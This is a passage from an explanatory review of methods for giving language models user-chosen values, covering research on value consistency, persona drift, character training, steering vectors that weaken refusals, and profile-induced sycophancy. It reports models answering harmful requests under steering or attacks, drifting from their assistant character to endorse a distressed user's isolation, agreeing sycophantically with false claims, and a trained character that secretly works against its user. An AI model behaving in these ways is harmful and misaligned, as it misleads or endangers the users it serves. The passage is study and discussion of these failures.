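where *r* is the number of times the model rejected the value in both tasks and *m* is the number of mismatches. Suppose that in 100 cases a model is in favour both times in 75, against both times in 10, and inconsistent in 15. Its statements match its choices 85% of the time, but *F*₁ is 20/35, or 0.57. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average in the study, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest, at 0.18. Guessing would give about 0.3.

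GPT-4o-mini also scored higher in scenarios set in the United States (0.67) than in those set in the Philippines (0.47). Its widest gaps included "independent" and "choosing own goals", both part of self-direction, the value Mara puts first.

Some of these mismatches are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem, because an action usually involves more than one value. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected social power and then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but a manager can do all of these things without wanting power for its own sake.

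None of the models had a value in its prompt, so the gap is between statements and choices that both come from training. The models also picked their "actions" from written descriptions. An agent that searches job sites and sends applications over many steps has more opportunities to depart from Ben's priorities. Neither this test nor the one by Han and colleagues covers that kind of work.

### Values that change with the situation

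Ben's circumstances will also vary from one conversation to the next. Zhang and colleagues studied how such changes affect the values in a model's answers. They described situations to 106 models, then asked them survey questions. The situations varied in four ways: the economy, social norms, risk in the community, and social hierarchy. Each had five levels, for a total of 625 combinations.

Norms had the widest influence, significantly changing eight of Schwartz's ten values, and hierarchy changed six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily. Universalism and benevolence hardly changed, which is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found when they told models to reject those two. Under the harshest conditions, achievement, hedonism and stimulation fell markedly.

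Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. A person who values adventure may still want a steady wage in a recession, and advice that ignored the recession would be bad. But the sensitivity also makes a stored profile harder to use. If Mara mentions that her town has lost its main employer, the model may give less weight to stimulation because of the general mood of the message, even though her priorities haven't changed.

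When models reasoned in writing before answering, the situation had less influence overall, but descriptions of risk had 13% more. The measure of total influence fell from 1.58 to 1.39, a 12% drop, although Zhang and colleagues report it as 8%.

Their evidence that models are inconsistent from one run to the next is weaker. When asked each question five times with little randomness, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave varying answers to more than half of the questions, but the task was predicting which emoji went with a tweet, which is subjective but has little to do with values.

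### How an instruction fades

The product keeps Ben's sentence in the context for the whole conversation, but the other text keeps growing. Attention heads take a weighted average over all of it, so the sentence's influence depends on its share of the total weight. Suppose his sentence and everything else each have a weight of 4 at the start, so the sentence supplies half of the average. If the weight of everything else grows to 36 after a dozen exchanges, the same sentence supplies a tenth.

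The numbers are invented, and real attention heads can give an instruction more weight than its length would suggest. But the effect does seem to occur. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Li and others, who found that models kept to personas set in a system prompt significantly less after a few turns. Li's group attributed this to "attention decay", a gradual decline in the models' attention to the system prompt.

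If that explanation is right, repeating Ben's sentence close to his latest message should restore some of its influence, and vectors and adapters may have an advantage over text. A program adds a vector at full strength to every token, however long the conversation gets, and an adapter also acts on every token. The growing conversation could still outweigh them, because it changes the activations they act on. Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored one answer per dilemma, so we can't tell from their comparison whether vectors or adapters keep their influence better than text does by the twentieth exchange.

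### The Assistant Axis

A model's default character can also change during a conversation, even when nobody has given it an instruction. Developers train chatbots to behave as helpful assistants, and Lu and colleagues looked for that character in the activations of the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts per role. A second model discarded the answers that didn't play the part. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer, and they did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is

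*v* = *a*(assistant) − *a*(roles),

where *a*(assistant) is the average activation for the model as itself and *a*(roles) is the average over all the roles it played fully. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards the assistant's end, and hermits, bards and ghosts lie towards the other. Much the same direction also accounts for the largest share of the differences between the roles themselves.

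One study tested whether the character lasts by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models under test had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant's end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

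A model's position on the axis depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The drift can reverse. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal insider information, then moved back towards the assistant end of the axis as the user asked for ordinary explanations. By the end it refused a harmful request in half of the attempts, though it had consistently answered such requests before.

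So Ben's model would probably keep its usual character while he compares two pension schemes, but it might drift if he writes that he has felt trapped for years. In two of Lu and colleagues' test conversations with a distressed user, the model ended up endorsing the user's wish to withdraw from other people. A model in that state might also endorse a resignation letter. The test included no instructions, so we don't know whether this kind of drift also weakens a value the user has saved.

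Lu and colleagues found a way to hold the character in place. At each of several layers, they compute how far the activation *h* lies along the axis and raise it if it falls below a floor τ:

*h* becomes *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0),

with *v* scaled to a length of 1. If the floor is 5 and an activation lies at 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3*v*. An activation at 6 stays as it is. ConVA uses the same idea for a single value, adding only as much of the vector as a token lacks. With the floor at about the assistant's usual position, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around their training, and their scores on four tests of ability didn't suffer.

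Simulated users may not behave like real ones, and none of the three models was a leading commercial system or used step-by-step reasoning in the test.

### Training a character from a written constitution

If training gives a model its default character, more training can give it a different one. Companies such as Anthropic do this with their own models but haven't published the full details. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built an open version of this training and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

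The method starts with a constitution, which here means about ten statements in the first person that describe a character. The humorous one includes a statement about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious subjects. For Ben, one might write "I look first at what someone could lose." Training then has two stages:

1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The smaller model answers the same questions without it. DPO then trains the smaller model to favour the answers that are in character.
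2. The smaller model writes about itself, in 10,000 letters, diary entries, biographies and similar texts, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on this material.

In both stages they leave the constitution out of the training examples, so the model has to produce the character without it. In effect, the method turns a prompted value into a trained one. (Both stages train LoRA adapters, which the researchers then merge.)

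Maiya and colleagues made eleven characters for each model. Most are defined by their manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. The researchers consider three of the eleven to be more directly related to values: one that cares about all living beings, one that puts humanity's flourishing first, and one that secretly works against the user.

Since self-descriptions are unreliable, the researchers tested which traits the models preferred in practice. They gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one in its answer without naming it, and had a judge model identify the choice. They repeated this 25,000 times and ranked the traits using Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving character. Training also made the models less likely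 to choose traits that conflicted with the trained character but weren't mentioned in the constitution.

### Keeping character under pressure

Maiya and colleagues then compared character training with two other ways of producing the same characters, a system prompt that contained the constitution and a steering vector. All the models answered 500 ordinary questions, then answered them again with an added instruction to drop the act or reply neutrally. There were eight versions of that instruction. They tested whether a classifier could identify the character from each answer.

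The system prompts were not very robust, and models often returned to their usual helpful manner. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Character training was the most robust on average across the three models, and its two stages together worked better than the first alone.

In a second test, the trained model continued a conversation that already contained a reply from the original, untrained model. The first two rows below show how well the classifier recognised the intended character in the continuation, where 1 is perfect. For the other rows, a judge model compared pairs of answers to the 500 ordinary questions.

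| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after an untrained reply, first stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after an untrained reply, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Trained answer more coherent than prompted one | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Trained answer more coherent than steered one | 78% | 94% | 82% |

Steering might have done better with more careful settings. Maiya and colleagues tuned the steering strengths by hand to 0.7 on Llama, 4 on Qwen and 525 on Gemma. They consider the need for this tuning a drawback of steering, which seems fair.

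The pressure test favours training in another way. When a user tells a model to stop playing a part, a model whose character comes from a prompt can obey, and by the usual standards it should. The same request is ambiguous for the trained model, because its new character is now its normal one. But some of the eight instructions only asked for a neutral style. A model that stays sarcastic after such an instruction has ignored the user, so robustness on this test partly means disobeying instructions.

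Whether that is good depends on who chose the character. A company may want its model to stay honest however hard a user pushes. Ben may want his model to apply his priorities even when he is tired and tempted, but he will also want to be able to change them, and deleting a sentence is easier than retraining a model.

### How deep do trained values go?

Maiya and colleagues interpret their results as a deep change in character, but the Assistant Axis study is evidence against assuming that trained characters are generally deep. The three models in that study had been through their developers' full training, yet some left their default character within 15 turns without anyone trying to make them. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model towards a particular character but "only loosely tethers" it there.

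The two results are compatible. Maiya and colleagues challenged their models directly but never beyond the second turn, while Lu and colleagues applied gentler pressure for much longer. A character could withstand an order to drop it and still fade over a long emotional conversation. Lu and colleagues' models might also have drifted less if they had gone through something like the second stage of character training. Neither group tested a trained character, a prompt and a vector in the same long conversation.

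Training may also change what a model says about itself more than what it does, the usual complaint about prompts. Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions described themselves more consistently when asked repeatedly, and the traits they reported correlated more as they do in people. But the self-descriptions of instruction-tuned models like these failed to predict their behaviour.

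Training isn't always necessary either. Zhang and colleagues looked for the least demanding method that would shift each of Schwartz's ten values by a set amount in survey answers. A prompt was enough for six values on Llama 3.2 3B and seven on Qwen2.5 7B. Power was one of the values that required training on both models, even though it had been one of the easiest to move by changing the situation.

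A company may also replace the model. Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases from the same family differ measurably in the values they express. Ben's sentence would carry over to the new model, though its effect might be larger or smaller. A vector or an adapter is made for a particular model, so someone would have to rebuild it for the new one.

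## What do these methods cost in safety and quality?

Whoever rebuilds Ben's security vector for a new model also has to check what else the vector changes. Too much steering makes text incoherent. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's comparison, the methods that matched users' values best got the lowest marks for logic and still served some values worse than others. A less obvious problem is that a vector can change which requests a model refuses, even if its makers used only harmless text to build it.

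### Why a harmless vector can weaken refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and others found in 2024 that whether a model refuses depends largely on one direction in its activations. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the model's average activation for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones, much as they would make a simple value vector. The model refuses more when they add this direction and less when they remove it.

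If *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1, then *r* · *h* measures how far an activation *h* points towards refusing. Steering with a value vector *v* changes this score to

*r* · (*h* + α*v*) = *r* · *h* + α(*r* · *v*).

In an invented example, *r* is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the model refuses when the score is above 2. A harmful request produces the activation (2, 2, 1), which scores 2.8, so the model refuses. Someone then adds a stimulation vector for Mara, (−2, −1, 2), at a strength of 0.5. The texts used to make the vector may have been about harmless topics such as rock climbing. The activation becomes (1, 1.5, 2) and the score falls to 1.8, so the model answers the harmful request.

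### Two audits of steering

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They steered six open models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used nine vectors, each for a behaviour such as sycophancy, openness or self-awareness. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the models answered harmful requests, with and without two simple attacks meant to get around their training.

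Without an attack, steering usually changed the share of harmful requests answered by less than 15 percentage points. With an attack, the change exceeded 30 points for some behaviours, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen answered 4% of harmful requests normally, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when the researchers combined that steering with an attack.

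A vector's topic was a poor predictor of its effect on refusals. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally weakened refusals, but vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems strengthened them. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Under one of the attacks, the correlation between overlap and the change in harmful answers was −0.92 or stronger on five of the six models, though with only nine vectors per model.

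None of the nine vectors represented one of Schwartz's values. The result for openness suggests that Mara's stimulation vector might weaken refusals, and one could guess that Ben's security vector would strengthen them. But guessing from a vector's topic would have failed for some of the nine, so it would be safer to measure each vector's overlap with the refusal direction, which takes little computation once that direction has been found.

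A model that refuses harmful requests more often may also refuse more harmless ones. On the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased these false refusals, while the one for self-awareness reduced them. The paper's conclusion mentions only the increase. If a security vector also increased false refusals, Ben's model might decline to discuss ordinary investments.

The steered models could still answer knowledge questions. Their accuracy on two tests mostly stayed within 5 points of normal, although on one test Llama 2 lost up to 8.5 points and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained up to 12.

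In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a company might add to make its product more useful. One makes the model more compliant, and the other makes it answer in JSON, a format that other software can read. They made both vectors from harmless requests and tested them on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Both worked as intended. On Gemma, for example, the first reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

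Both vectors also made all three models answer harmful requests more often. On a standard test of 400 such requests, compliance steering raised the share that Llama 3 answered from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, since the compliance vector is a reversed refusal direction. The JSON vector's effect is more worrying because that vector has nothing to do with refusing, yet it raised Llama 2's share from 0% to 11.5%. On an adaptive test, in which an attacking program responds to the model's answers, Llama 2's share rose from 77% to 89% with the JSON vector and to 95% with the compliance vector.

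The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because automated judges disagree about how often the model refuses. On another set of harmful requests, the unsteered Llama 3 refused 86% according to one judge and 25% according to another. The compliance vector clearly lowered these rates, to 30% and 11%, while the JSON vector lowered them slightly, to 83% and 23%.

Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to the beginning of the answer. Steering changed the models' probabilities most for the first few tokens, where a model normally starts either to refuse or to help. The rest of the answer tends to follow from that opening, as in Zhu and Zhu's "Sorry" example.

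### Repairing the vectors

One repair is to subtract whatever part of the vector lies along the refusal direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*r* · *v*) *r*.

For Mara's invented vector, *r* · *v* is −2, so *v*′ is (−0.8, 0.6, 2). Adding *v*′ leaves the refusal score at 2.8. But *v*′ is shorter than *v* (2.2 instead of 3) and points in a different direction, so it may have lost some of the stimulation as well.

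Li and colleagues tried this on all six models. The table shows their results under the attack where they reported the clearest effects. "Average change" is how much steering raised or lowered the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over all vectors and strengths.

| Model | Correlation between overlap and effect | Average change, original vectors | Average change, repaired vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
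| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.93 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.92 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.95 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.94 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

Across all tests, the repair removed 11% to 25% of the effect, depending on the model. That is surprisingly little, given how well the overlap predicted the effect. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, in which case a vector that overlaps with one probably overlaps with others too. Alternatively, the later layers may turn the repaired vector back into something that affects refusals.

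Xiong and colleagues changed the examples instead. They made a new compliance vector from 50 harmless requests paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals, and tested it on Llama 3 8B:

| Vector | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered, standard test | Harmful requests answered, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance, harmless examples only | 0% | 36% | 93% |
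| Compliance, mixed examples | 1% | 5% | 76% |

(The figures for the standard test differ slightly from the 2% and 38.5% in their main experiment.)

The mixed examples removed nearly all of the added harm on the standard test and most of it on the adaptive one. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 73% without steering. So the repair works well in this one case, but it doesn't make the model safer than it was before steering. A value vector might need a different mixture, since its examples express a value and don't involve refusing.

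Adapters can have these problems too. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Qi and others, who found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. They also cite Razin and others, who found that DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and the rejected reply while making both less probable. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen reply and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth. With β at 0.5, the margin *m* is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.8, which DPO treats as an improvement. The lost probability has to go to other replies, and in the worst cases Razin's group found, it went to replies with the opposite meaning. Neither finding comes from value adapters, but both are reasons to test these adapters for safety.

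### When a profile makes the model too agreeable

Values given in a prompt share a compliance direction that makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so text can weaken refusals too. But most research on stored text has studied a different problem, sycophancy. If Ben writes that a permanent job can never be lost, a good adviser corrects him, no matter how much he values security.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often models agree with users when they shouldn't. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users, each containing a claim that a good answer should question or correct. They counted an answer that did neither as inappropriate agreement, so models weren't penalized for agreeing with true claims. An automated grader, which matched human labels on about 92% of test items, scored 14 models, including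 versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile (one paragraph) | +7.0 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long series of science, maths and coding questions | +2.4 |
| A long conversation with a user, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
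| The science, maths and coding questions, no profile | −1.5 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |

The effect of the user's own profile was positive on all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points on Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 on GPT-4o Mini. It was the same size whether or not the stakes were high. Another person's profile changed little, so the extra text alone can't explain the effect. The profile has to fit the user, as profiles are meant to.

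These users and their messages were synthetic, and the researchers designed the messages to invite agreement, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole chat history or a memory profile condensed from it, and asked the models about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In all ten, forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it neither said nor implied that the person had done anything wrong.

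| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

On three of the models, a short profile did far more damage than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be due more to the accompanying instruction to personalise than to the information in the profile. If so, rewriting the instruction could be an easy way to reduce the damage. The results for GPT-5.1 show that the damage isn't inevitable, at least with this kind of profile.

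*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that stored memories led to more sycophantic errors than plain chat history did on questions with a correct answer, across three memory systems and five models. It also reports that extracting the memories added substantially to the problem. The reason may be that a summary keeps what a user believes but drops the doubts she expressed along with it, though this is only a guess.

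A model may be sycophantic even when the user doesn't push for agreement. *PersistBench* (2026) uses objective questions and puts the user's opinion only in the stored memories, but models may still repeat a false belief, flatter the user's view of herself, or defer to expertise she has claimed. *OP-Bench* (2026) also separates agreement with false facts from agreement with exaggerated claims about values. For example, if Ben says that anyone who joins a start-up is irresponsible, a model can respect his priorities without agreeing with his judgement of everyone else.

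None of these studies tested a Schwartz profile. Such a profile lists priorities but no opinions about the world, so it may do less harm than a memory that records what someone believes. Still, a profile that puts security first could lead a model to exaggerate how often start-ups fail. To prevent this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a question calls for factual correction. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system similarly makes no adjustment when none of the nineteen values is relevant. That wouldn't help with the start-up question, though, because Ben's values and the facts both matter there.

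Jain and colleagues propose showing users which stored details influenced an answer and letting them reduce personalisation. A model could also compare its answer with the one it would give without any stored details.

Training a model on a value can have the same side effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained Llama 3.2 3B to score well on them. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. Each value also had a scheme that favoured its opposite. Models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap went in either direction.

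Fine-tuning on people's choices made the models in PRISM-X more sycophantic, but the choices themselves may not be the main cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for the more agreeable reply in three other datasets of such choices, and it was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate.

### The risks of a good fit

Some risks grow as the methods improve. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that advice matched to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive to that person, whoever gives it. If the start-up's recruiter had Ben's and Mara's profiles, the recruiter could use them to persuade both without lying. The message to Ben could leave out the excitement and describe the start-up's eighteen months of funding and its notice period, while the one to Mara could promise that nobody would tell her what to do.

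Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't test this, and the trial at Google DeepMind gives some reason to doubt it, because people with personalised chatbots were at first less willing to take the chatbots' advice. But those people knew, or could easily notice, that the chatbot remembered them or had a profile of them. Ben would get no such clue from a recruiter's email. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that no change to the method can separate useful advice from persuasion, so the protection has to come from how companies use it, for example by telling people when a text has been tailored to their values.

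A value profile is also sensitive information. Because values are linked to voting, a list of nineteen scores may reveal something about a person's politics even if it never mentions a party. A company can get such information without a questionnaire. In Jain and colleagues' study, 71% of the students said GPT-4.1 Mini had inferred their political views somewhat accurately from two weeks of everyday chats.

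Poole and Jahanbakhsh think profiles should be used only with informed consent that people can withdraw, whether the profile comes from a questionnaire or from behaviour. How much withdrawing consent can undo depends on the method. If Ben's profile is text, he can delete a sentence. If it only sets the strengths of shared vectors, the company can delete those few numbers, and the vectors themselves contain nothing about him. A user embedding like the one in PRISM-X is harder to undo. The company can delete Ben's weights, but his ratings also helped shape the components that all users share, and removing their influence would probably require retraining.

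### Who sets the limits?

The usual compromise, as in OpenAI's Model Spec, is to let users choose values within limits that they can't change.

The argument for letting users choose a model's values is that Schwartz's values aren't good or bad in themselves, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh stress, and a company that trains one set of priorities into its model imposes them on everyone. But a user's choice may harm other people, which is the argument for limits. Mara is free to risk her own savings, but her love of excitement doesn't justify a model helping her risk someone else's. There is also evidence for the worries about some values, since steering a model towards power made it break more ethical rules in Han, Lim and colleagues' text games.

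A critic could object that limits aren't neutral either. A rule against helping people control others may often affect people who put power first, but will hardly ever affect those who put benevolence first. The critic could also point to Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, where the advice fitted power-minded users less well than it fitted most people.

That result is better evidence about defaults than about limits, though, because personalisation improved the match for these users a good deal without changing the rules. A critic of the limits would need to show that models refuse legitimate requests more often from people with certain values. For example, a model might help Ben negotiate a longer notice period but lecture an ambitious colleague who asks how to win a promotion over a rival.

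At present, the rules are written mostly by companies. Rules based on something like the moral graph of Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, which is built from many people's judgements, would answer the complaint that a company is imposing its own values. But they would still suit a person with rare priorities less well than they suit other people.

The safety audits add a technical version of the objection. If Mara's stimulation vector opposes the refusal direction and Ben's security vector doesn't, a developer who wants to protect refusals has to weaken or alter her vector but not his. Mara would then get less of what she asked for than Ben, even though nobody decided that stimulation matters less than security.
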